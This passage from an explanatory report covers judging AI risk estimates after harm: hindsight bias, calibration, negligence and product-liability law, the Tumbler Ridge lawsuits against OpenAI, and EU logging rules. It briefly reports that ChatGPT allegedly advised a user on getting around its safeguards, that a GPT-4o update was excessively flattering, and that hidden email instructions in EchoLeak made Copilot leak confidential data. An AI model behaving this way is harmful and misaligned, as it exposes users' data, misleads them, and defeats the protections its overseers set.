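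The hospital can also use its records to check the policy as a whole. Hoessly (2026) proves in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model does better than treating everybody only if the event rate among patients below the threshold is lower than the threshold. At this hospital, that means the policy does better only if fewer than 5% of the patients with estimates under 5% deteriorate. The patients on blood thinners fail this test because 9% of them deteriorate, even though the whole group of patients with estimates near 3% passes it easily.

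According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), American courts use the Hand formula most openly, while other common-law countries rely on similar reasoning less explicitly and may also weigh the social usefulness of the conduct. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now attribute to him.

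### What the doctor saw

A correct risk estimate can still mislead if the screen doesn't show how uncertain it is. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models should indicate this uncertainty, because a model developed from a different sample of patients would have given a different estimate. They describe a man who wants a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk is at least 5%. The model's standard calculation gives 5.1%, but the average of all the risks consistent with the data is 4.7%, so the better decision is to skip the biopsy.

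The hospital's 3% estimate might have had a range of 2.5% to 3.5%, or of 1% to 8%. Leaving out the first range would have made no difference, because every value in it is below the 5% threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes the same point about statins, which doctors often prescribe when the ten-year risk of heart disease reaches 10%. A range of 30% to 95% may be acceptable, but the narrower range of 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes the 10% threshold.

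A range of 1% to 8% would not by itself have required admission, since the best single figure was still 3%. It might have led the doctor to wait for another blood test or watch the patient for a few more hours. Riley and colleagues suggest gathering more information when much of the range lies on each side of the threshold. The panel therefore needs evidence that a better screen would have changed what doctors do before it finds the screen at fault. It could give doctors the files of similar patients, show some the original screen and others a screen with the range, and compare their decisions.

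The range may be wrong too. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested uncertainty ranges for predictions about Alzheimer's disease. The ranges included the true value as often as they should have overall, but in 57 of the 68 combinations tested, they included it too rarely for the highest-risk subgroup. A narrow range around 3% would have been falsely reassuring about a patient on blood thinners if the tool was wrong about that whole group.

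### What the doctor knew

Doctors usually have information about a patient that the tool lacks, and a calibrated estimate does not guarantee that they will combine that information with the estimate well. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this using a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw.

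In one of these groups, the visible cards tended to mislead players in the same direction as the AI's error. For instance, when the pile had fewer red cards than the AI's figure implied, players saw too many red ones. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in this group were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the best guess than those in the other two groups. The game was simple and the players were not experts, but the result shows why a panel can't infer from good calibration alone that the tool was helping its users.

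In the hospital's timeline, the only new fact the doctor had was a normal blood result, which would have lowered the risk if it had any effect. Suppose a nurse had also reported that the patient had become confused. If confusion is four times as common among patients who go on to deteriorate as among those who don't, the odds rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a probability of about 11%. The estimate would still have been right for the information the tool had, but the doctor should have admitted the patient. The factor of four has to come from earlier records or published research, because a panel that guesses it after hearing about the injury will probably guess too high.

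The panel should also ask what the doctor would have done without the tool. Lehner and Yeo distinguish cases that a person missed because of an AI from those the person would have missed anyway. They warn that experts looking back tend to be sure they would not have made the mistake. The reviewers' blind estimates are better evidence than such hindsight. Four of the six reviewers gave estimates below 5%, so under the hospital's rule they would have sent the patient home even without the AI.

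### The possible findings

The panel can now match its evidence to a finding. More than one of these may be true of the same case.

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Sound estimate and bad luck | The tool's record is close to 3%, both overall and in groups the panel chose in advance. The threshold and screen were reasonable, and the doctor knew nothing that put the risk above 5%. |
| Faulty estimate that contributed to the injury | Facts available at 14:10 place the patient in a group that deteriorates at well over 5%. A correct estimate would have led to admission, and admission would probably have prevented the injury. |
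| Faulty estimate with no effect on the outcome | The tool is miscalibrated, but the correct figure was also below 5%, or the injury would have happened in hospital too. |
| Faulty threshold | Costs and benefits that managers could have known when they set the threshold put the break-even risk below 3%. |
| Poor display | The screen hid the number or a range that included 5%, and doctors act differently when they see it. |
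| Faulty action | The doctor had a fact that the tool lacked, and earlier records show that it raises the risk above 5%. |
| Not enough evidence | The hospital has too few similar patients to tell 3% from 9%. |

Whether a fault affected the outcome matters a great deal when somebody seeks compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, told its participants that a legally relevant fault must pass three tests: a careful person would have acted differently, the harm would not have happened without the fault, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. If a tool gave 3% when the correct figure was 4.2%, the error would fail the second test, since the patient would have gone home either way. The developer should still correct it, because the same error could matter for a patient just above the threshold.

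A good record also does not excuse an identifiable fault. Lehner and Yeo describe a 2023 study in which Cruise's driverless taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week after the study came out, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the taxis' licence. Lehner and Yeo present this as one freak accident outweighing a strong safety record, but pulling over with someone trapped underneath is a mistake engineers can find and fix, however rarely it happens.

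### If the patient had recovered

Before the panel signs its report, it should ask of each finding whether it would have written the same thing if the patient had gone home and recovered. It could still write "The tool underestimates the risk for patients who take blood thinners", because the count would only fall from 90 in 1,000 to 89. It could not write "The doctor should have realised that something was wrong" unless the report names something the doctor could have noticed. The test applies to judgments about the quality of the estimate, threshold, screen and decision, but not to the question of what caused the injury, which would not arise without an injury.

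Panel members may find this hard to imagine honestly, but they can check each finding against their ratings of the control patients, who did stay well.

A good outcome can also make a bad decision look good. Lerch and colleagues open their paper with a Latin epigram from 1607 in which a man named Ancus gives bad advice that happens to turn out well, and people call him wise. To avoid the same mistake, the panel should record the decoy patient's discharge at 7% as a faulty action, unless the doctor had a good reason to break the rule.

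## How courts treat risk estimates after harm

If the injured patient sues, a court, much like the panel, will have to decide whether the discharge was reasonable given what the doctor knew at 15:20. The test in negligence law is what a reasonable person would have done before the outcome was known. But people sue only after harm, so whoever decides the claim usually knows how the case ended before hearing any evidence about the 3% estimate.

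The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is a well-known example of a court resisting hindsight. In 1947 two men were left paralysed after minor operations. The court accepted that disinfectant had seeped into their spinal anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. Doctors knew about this danger by the time of the appeal, but Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The Court of Appeal found no negligence because doctors had not known about the danger in 1947.

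The judges could date that knowledge because a textbook had described the danger in 1951. Everyone at the hospital knew that a discharged patient might deteriorate, so a judge would have to decide how large the risk looked that afternoon. Hindsight distorts this kind of judgment.

### Legal devices against hindsight

American federal courts and English courts can both try a case in stages, deciding whether the defendant was at fault before hearing evidence about the size of the loss. In a malpractice case, a jury would then decide whether the doctor was careless without hearing about the patient's years of care. This might help, since reviewers seem to be harsher when an injury is permanent. But the jury would still know from the trial itself that something had gone wrong. Claimants' lawyers also object that staging hides the suffering the defendant's conduct caused, and a second trial takes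 time and money.

Expert evidence on the prior probability is the courtroom equivalent of probability stabilising, which reduced hindsight bias in the flood experiment. But each side may bring its own expert, one estimating 3% and the other 9%, and both experts usually know the outcome. English courts can order the parties to share one expert, which avoids a contest between hired witnesses but makes the court depend on one person's estimate.

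English law also defers to doctors' practice. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. The test lets a judge consider more than the size of the risk. If five of six outcome-blind reviewers found the discharge acceptable, that is good evidence for the doctor. The test is less useful for a new AI tool, because doctors may not yet have an accepted practice for using it.

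The business judgment rule gives company directors in the United States stronger protection. If they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, courts generally won't ask whether their decision was wise. In 2009, for example, a Delaware judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The usual justification is that directors who had to pay for every failed risk would take too few risks. But the rule mainly covers claims against directors by or on behalf of their own company, so it doesn't protect the company when people it has injured sue.

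American courts also exclude some evidence of later repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a safety measure taken after the harm to prove negligence or a defect. If a hospital lowered its threshold from 5% to 3% after an injury, the patient's lawyers could not present the change as proof that 5% had been careless. Without such a rule, a defendant might delay a repair until after the trial. But a judge may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The jury must then avoid treating the repair as proof of negligence or a defect, which is as hard as ignoring the outcome.

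### Rodgers v. Christie

A court may never decide whether an estimate was sound. New Jersey's courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates the risk that a defendant will flee or endanger the community if released before trial. June Rodgers's son was murdered, allegedly by a man who had been granted pretrial release days earlier. She sued the foundation responsible for the formula, arguing that the assessment was a defective product.

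Rodgers lost because the formula was not a "product" under New Jersey's product liability law. Writing for a federal appeals court in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020) gave two reasons. The foundation did not distribute the formula commercially, which Rodgers had not contested. The formula was also neither tangible property nor anything similar, since the law does not treat information, guidance and recommendations as products. Krause added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech concerns under the First Amendment.

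The courts therefore did not assess the formula's accuracy, which would have required following everyone released with the same scores and counting how many later committed violence. The lower court had also held that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged a close enough causal link between the formula and the murder, but the appeals court did not need to decide that point.

A dismissal like this keeps hindsight out completely, but it protects a badly wrong formula as well as a sound one. The decision also has limited reach, because it is not binding precedent and the judges were predicting how New Jersey's highest court would read a state law. A developer that sells its tool to hospitals could not rely on the point about commercial distribution. Courts may also be growing more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed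 against the chatbot company Character.AI to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas it expressed.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, counts 41 suits in California against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district. By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn or was at fault.

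The dispute is easier to follow if one separates the automated flag, the human decision whether to call the police, and the legal duty to warn.

Both sides agree that an automated system flagged the account. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that staff then reviewed whether the account had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). In their lawsuits, the plaintiffs say the system flagged it for "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

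A flag is not a prediction that an attack will happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of the users go on to attack someone. The risk for a flagged account is then 0.02%. A court would need the real counts before deciding what the people who saw the flag should have concluded from it.

Accounts of the human decision conflict. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, but that company leaders overruled them. O'Leary writes that, based on what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The plaintiffs also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal quotes another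 executive, Jason Kwon, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

If the employees did recommend a referral, their recommendation would be valuable evidence, because they made it eight months before the shooting and the outcome could not have influenced them. Messages written in June 2025 would be better evidence than what the employees remember now. The court should also ask how often reviewers recommended a referral for users who never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers were 100 times as likely to recommend one for a future attacker as for other flagged users. In the illustration above, a recommendation would then raise the estimated risk from 0.02% to about 2%.

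If OpenAI referred users who each had a 2% chance of carrying out an attack, it would make about 49 unneeded referrals for each one that concerned a future attacker. Many people would accept this to prevent a school shooting, and the plaintiffs could argue that requiring "imminent" planning set the threshold for referral far too high. OpenAI responds that it must protect the privacy of hundreds of millions of users as well as public safety. An unneeded referral could send armed police to the home of a teenager who was writing a story.

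OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer an account, and O'Leary says that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. A better rule in 2026 does not prove that the 2025 rule was unreasonable, although the plaintiffs may treat the company's statement as an admission of fault. The company made that statement knowing what had happened, and O'Leary attributes the change to its "continued learnings".

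Rule 407 might not keep all of this out of a trial. It covers only measures taken after the harm. In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The plaintiffs could probably use any change made before 10 February. They might also argue that OpenAI should have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the stricter criteria.

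Altman has also apologised, writing in a letter published in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The apology does not settle whether that decision was reasonable when it was made, because a person can sincerely regret a reasonable decision.

In a fair test of the decision, experienced threat assessors would review the conversations that OpenAI could see in June 2025, mixed with those from other accounts flagged that month. Without knowing what happened later, they would say which accounts they would have referred.

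Even if OpenAI decided carelessly, it is liable in negligence only if it owed the victims a duty of care. The plaintiffs rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a role like a therapist's for some users, including the attacker.

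OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the special duty arises when a patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". California's legislature wrote a similar limit into its law for therapists in 1985. Banning an account for violent content might not meet that condition if the user never named a victim. But the *Tarasoff* court extended an old duty to a new situation, and a court could do so again.

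The court in *Tarasoff* held that therapists may use their own judgment where professional opinion differs, and that "proof, aided by hindsight" that they judged wrongly does not establish negligence. If the plaintiffs persuade the judge to extend *Tarasoff* to OpenAI, the company could reasonably ask for the same protection. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a competent reviewer would have called the police in June 2025.

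The plaintiffs would also have to show that the call would probably have made a difference. Police might have taken away weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have visited once and closed the file. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia law.

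*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) lists eight claims in the province's complaint, some of which do not concern the missed warning. Those include carelessly supplying ChatGPT again to someone the company had banned, aiding and abetting the shooting, and defective design. They need a different information cut-off. The attacker opened a second account after the ban. What she wrote there cannot count against the June 2025 decision, but it can count in judging how OpenAI and ChatGPT behaved afterwards.

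The sides also describe ChatGPT's behaviour in the same conversations very differently. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a Mother Jones report that the chatbot advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times. The company adds that her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about newer, safer versions. A few harmful answers might outweigh many refusals, so the count can't settle the dispute, and neither can a handful of quotations chosen after the shooting.

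OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That argument seems to apply better to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that the company should have called the police.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed in full and allowed only narrow redactions. More of the conversations will therefore become public, and everyone who reads them will know the outcome.

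### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a company that uses explosives may have to pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was. Hindsight about how foreseeable the damage looked matters much less here, because the court does not have to decide whether the company took enough care. The outcome counts by design, because the purpose of the rule is to settle who should bear the loss.

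Product liability is strict only in that the injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, so a court judging an AI estimate has to do much of the same work as the review panel. If a tool gives a group of patients a 3% risk of deterioration and 3% of them deteriorate, it has worked as it should, even for the patient who was injured. A tool that gives 3% to patients on blood thinners, 9% of whom deteriorate, may well be defective, even if its developer tested it carefully.

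The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 law continues to govern earlier products. In the EU, a claim like Rodgers's would therefore start from the rule that software is a product, although the directive's preamble says that information is not. A court might have to decide whether a patient had complained about the software or only about the information it produced.

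A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after release. The later arrival of a better product or update is not enough on its own to make the earlier version defective, which guards against one kind of hindsight. A developer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own ignorance is not enough, and member states may restrict the defence.

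The disclosure rules may matter most to an injured patient, who can't inspect how the tool works. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

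Suppose a hospital in the EU used the tool, and the developer refused to hand over the tool's record for patients on blood thinners. The court could presume that the tool was defective without knowing whether 3% or 9% was right. The reason for this presumption would be the refusal rather than the injury, since a developer with a good record could avoid it by disclosing the record. National negligence law, not the directive, would still govern the doctor's decision to discharge the patient.

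### Whether results should matter at all

Philosophers call it moral luck when people's moral standing seems to depend on things they could not control. Thomas Nagel, who helped introduce the idea in the 1970s, used the example of a lorry driver who has neglected to check the brakes and may kill a child who runs into the road. An equally negligent driver who meets no child gets home safely. Nagel thought we judge the two differently even though we also believe people should answer only for what they control.

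Separating blame from the duty to compensate can reduce the conflict. The drivers made the same mistake, so they deserve the same criticism, but only the driver who killed a child owes compensation, because the other harmed nobody. At the hospital, a doctor who carelessly discharges two similar patients has been equally careless both times, even if only one patient is injured and has a claim.

This can still be hard on the unlucky driver, who may owe millions for a lapse that thousands of people commit every day. The legal scholar Tony Honoré defended this by arguing that people get the credit and benefits when their actions turn out well, so it is fair that they bear the losses when things go badly. Insurance softens the result by spreading the cost across all insured drivers, including the careful and lucky ones. New Zealand goes further and pays many accident victims from a public scheme,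 regardless of fault.

Punishment is harder to justify on these grounds, because it helps the victim less directly than money does. The philosopher David Lewis suggested thinking of punishment as a lottery. If two people shoot at their enemies and only one kills his target, the law usually punishes the killer more severely. But before the shots, both faced the same risk of the heavier punishment, so the law arguably treated them alike. Lewis was not sure that this made the practice just.

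The flood experiment suggests that ordinary people also separate blame from punishment. But courts do not fully separate blame from compensation. A judge who orders a hospital to pay for negligence also declares that someone was careless, and that finding can affect a doctor for years. If society wants to compensate every injured patient, a no-fault scheme can do so without treating bad luck as negligence.

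### What advisers learn from being sued

The legal scholar Omer Pelled has modelled courts that infer fault from the fact that an accident happened. This inference is a problem because it depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose again that patients deteriorate after 9% of careless discharges and 3% of careful ones, and that a court sees only the injury and finds against the doctor if carelessness is more likely than not. The injury triples the odds that the discharge was careless, so the court should find against the doctor only if more than a quarter of all discharges are careless.

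If fewer than a quarter of doctors are careless, no injured patient wins, and the law gives doctors no reason to take care. If carelessness then spreads past a quarter, every injured patient wins, and careful doctors pay for injuries caused by bad luck. This gives doctors a reason to take care, because careful doctors have a third as many injuries as careless ones, so carelessness falls and the court should go back to excusing everyone. Real doctors have other reasons to look after their patients, and real courts see more than the injury. But a court that knows only the outcome cannot reliably both excuse bad luck and deter carelessness.

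An AI developer can also respond by changing the estimate. Suppose it has to pay £80,000 whenever a patient with an estimate under 5% goes home and deteriorates, but pays nothing for an unnecessary admission. If it raises all 10,000 estimates from 3% to 6%, the hospital will admit everyone, and the developer will avoid about £24 million a year in payments. The admissions cost £4,000 each, or £40 million in total, and avert £24 million in losses, so the hospital and its patients are £16 million worse off.

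The inflated estimates would also be less informative, unless the developer multiplied every figure by the same factor and the hospital raised its threshold to match. If the developer instead raised every low figure to 6%, patients at 1% and 4% would look the same, and a patient whose risk really was 6% would no longer stand out. Doctors might start to ignore the tool. But mock jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had missed something an AI flagged, so a doctor who sensibly overruled an inflated 6% could be more likely to be found liable than one who had no tool.

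Weather forecasters have similarly overstated risk, though without being sued. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People are much more likely to complain about getting wet after a dry forecast than about carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian government pressed for more reporting. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the police. That may have been wise, since the old threshold may have been too high. But people whom a company reports needlessly are less visible than the victims of an attack, so we are unlikely to learn from political pressure alone when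 the threshold has become too low. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, called for openness rather than more reporting.

Courts may not be too harsh overall, because most people injured by negligence never sue. Localio and colleagues found in 1991 that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals had filed a malpractice claim. Excessive severity in the few cases that reach court might partly make up for all the others. But it would fall on unlucky defendants as well as careless ones, and it would still reward a developer for inflating its risk estimates.

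A court or regulator could remove much of that reward by judging developers on their whole record. Suppose a developer estimated a 3% risk of deterioration for each of 10,000 patients. If 300 deteriorated, the developer would owe nothing for any of them. If 900 did, it could owe compensation to those whom a correct estimate would have kept in hospital and protected from harm. If the developer had estimated 6% and only 300 deteriorated, it would have to explain the overestimate, and the hospital could claim back the cost of the extra beds.

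## Records that make a fair judgment possible

A court can judge a developer on its whole record only if someone has kept that record. Hospitals and developers have to start keeping it before they know which patient will be harmed, because much of the evidence does not last. Within weeks of an injury, the developer may have replaced the model, managers may have rewritten the discharge guideline, and the doctor may falsely remember worrying about a patient who seemed fine at the time.

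An organization can decide which records to keep by starting from the findings a panel might make and working back to the evidence each would require. To fault the threshold, for example, the panel must know what the threshold was that day and why the managers chose it.

### The injured patient's record

The table shows a complete record for the hospital's patient, and what the panel could not establish if an entry were missing.

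| Item | Entry | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and period | Serious deterioration within 48 hours of the estimate | Whether the event that the tool estimated actually happened |
| Exact estimate | 3.0%, from a single run | Whether the estimate was right, and which patients to compare this one with |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 | Whether the blood result came too late for the tool to use |
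| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, the developer's instructions, and the setting that controls randomness | Whether the tool would usually give this answer |
| Inputs | Age, sex, complaint, pulse, temperature, blood pressure, and medicines including a blood thinner | Whether the tool misread a fact or never had it |
| Retrieved material | That day's discharge guideline, and no letters from other hospitals | Whether a replay uses the same documents |
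| Screen | "3%" and a green "low risk" label, with no range | Whether the display misled the doctor |
| Threshold | Admit at 5% or above, with the managers' reasons | Whether the doctor followed the rule, and whether the rule was sensible |
| Action | Sent home at 15:20 | Whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew by then |
| Reason | "Below threshold, blood result normal, nothing new"; no override | Whether the doctor knew something the tool did not |
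| Outcome | Deteriorated the next morning, with permanent injury | Whether to count this patient among the deteriorations |

Hospital staff can easily forget to record which event and period the tool's estimate covers, because they all think they know. If the tool estimates the probability of deterioration within 48 hours, a patient who deteriorates after 50 hours counts as having stayed well. A panel without a written definition might count that case as a failure of the tool, especially if the injury was terrible.

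Recorded times are reliable only if the clocks that produced them are accurate. If the laboratory's clock ran an hour slow, the normal blood result would appear to have arrived at 13:50, and the panel would conclude that the tool had failed to use it.

The log should include every run, even those that staff discarded. In one in ten replays, the tool gave this patient an estimate above 5%. A doctor who wanted a bed for a similar patient and ran the tool seven times would have about an even chance of getting at least one estimate high enough. If the hospital kept only the last run, reviewers could not tell from the log that the doctor had rerun the tool to get that estimate.

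Staff are most likely to skip the reason, because they have to type it. The hospital could ask for one only when a doctor overrides the rule, but then the panel would learn nothing about a doctor who followed the rule despite a worrying sign. A compromise is to ask at every discharge whether the doctor knows anything important that is missing from the tool's data, and to require an explanation only after a "yes". OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs still disagree about what the company's reviewers recommended in June 2025. A dated note from each reviewer would probably have settled that.

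### Everyone else's record

Reviewers need the tool's record with other patients to conclude that its estimate was sound and the outcome was bad luck, so the hospital needs the estimates and outcomes for all 10,000 patients, including those who went home and stayed well.

Records should distinguish missing outcomes from good ones. Suppose the hospital knows that 310 of the 10,000 patients deteriorated and 9,290 stayed well, but has lost touch with the other 400. The true rate of deterioration could be anywhere from 3.1%, if all 400 stayed well, to 7.1%, if they all deteriorated. It is probably near the lower end, but a database that records "no readmission" as "well" would hide the uncertainty.

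Patients who go to another hospital cause the same problem. If 340 patients deteriorated and one in eight went elsewhere, this hospital would count about 298, and a tool that slightly understated the risk would look almost exactly right. Linking records between hospitals would find most of the missing cases. Otherwise, staff could phone a random sample of discharged patients. Making 1,000 five-minute calls would take about 83 hours.

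Frequent updates also weaken the record. If the developer replaces the model every month, each version gives an estimate near 3% to only about 830 patients. If the true risk is 3%, about 25 of them will deteriorate, give or take 10, and that range is too wide to distinguish a 3% risk from a 4% one. The hospital can partly solve this by keeping the old inputs so that the developer can run each new version on last year's patients, as long as it did not train that version on their outcomes.

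### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues drew up a broader list for investigating AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. The list's three categories are activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information.

Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. They include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any files or web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and timestamps. At the hospital, such a log could show that the software had reported a missing blood test to the model as normal.

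The documentation should identify the AI's exact version and settings, and list what changed between versions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes that each looked beneficial had done harm together. Investigators may also need to run the system themselves, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to set up secure access for them in advance.

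Tool information covers what each tool could do, which version the agent used and any errors. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that gives generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The hospital's tool might similarly have given 3% because its request for the patient's old records failed. Without the error message, a panel could easily conclude there were no old records.

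EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the problem with missing logs. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Investigators cannot tell from the public information whether Copilot misclassified the instructions as the user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different fixes.

The list would capture the 3%, since it covers everything the system produces. But it has no entry for the event and period, the threshold, or what the doctor did with the advice and why. The larger gap is in the records of patients who came to no harm. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and note that some approved customers of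 Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing.

With a 30-day limit, the hospital would have logs for about 820 patients with estimates near 3% at any one time. A year later, it would have only the logs of patients whose injuries led to an investigation.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe, even if none has happened yet. An emergency department would surely qualify. If the hospital kept these logs for every patient and added the outcomes, the panel would have most of what it needs.

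### The EU's rules on logs

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records, but not yet. Its logging rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

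The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require logs to include an estimate, a threshold or a reason for an override. A developer might argue that a log reading "assessment completed, 14:10" was enough, though it would be hard to monitor a risk tool without recording the risks it estimates.

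Hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk AI system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The duty covers only logs under their control, so a hospital may have few to keep if its supplier stores them. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, says developers have the same six-month minimum for logs but must keep technical documentation for ten years. A panel that meets after seven months might therefore have the tool's full documentation but no record of the 3% estimate it gave.

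Six months is too short to keep logs for a negligence claim, because an injured adult in England usually has three years to sue, counted from the injury or from when they learned of it. Six months can also be too short for testing the AI's advice on a particular group of patients. A group that gains 100 patients a year would take more than three years to reach the minimum of 334 that follows from Modenesi and colleagues' rule. The Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could reasonably expect a hospital to keep its logs for years.

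The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment and policing, they now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* places AI embedded in medical devices in the later group, which probably includes the hospital's tool.

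Many existing tools may be exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to systems that developers put on the market before the relevant date only after their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act also lets the Commission limit device makers' logging duties where sector law already gives equal protection.

### Reporting a serious incident

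Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents to the national authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition of a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, or certain other harms. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or user learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a complete one.

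According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the hospital cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duties itself.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. The ban on altering the system before telling the authorities has gaps. It covers only investigations, so a developer might claim that a routine update was not part of one, and it applies only after the report, which may come two weeks after the injury. Patients also shouldn't have to keep using a faulty tool while officials examine it. A developer can preserve the evidence and still fix the tool by saving a working copy of the old version before making any repair.

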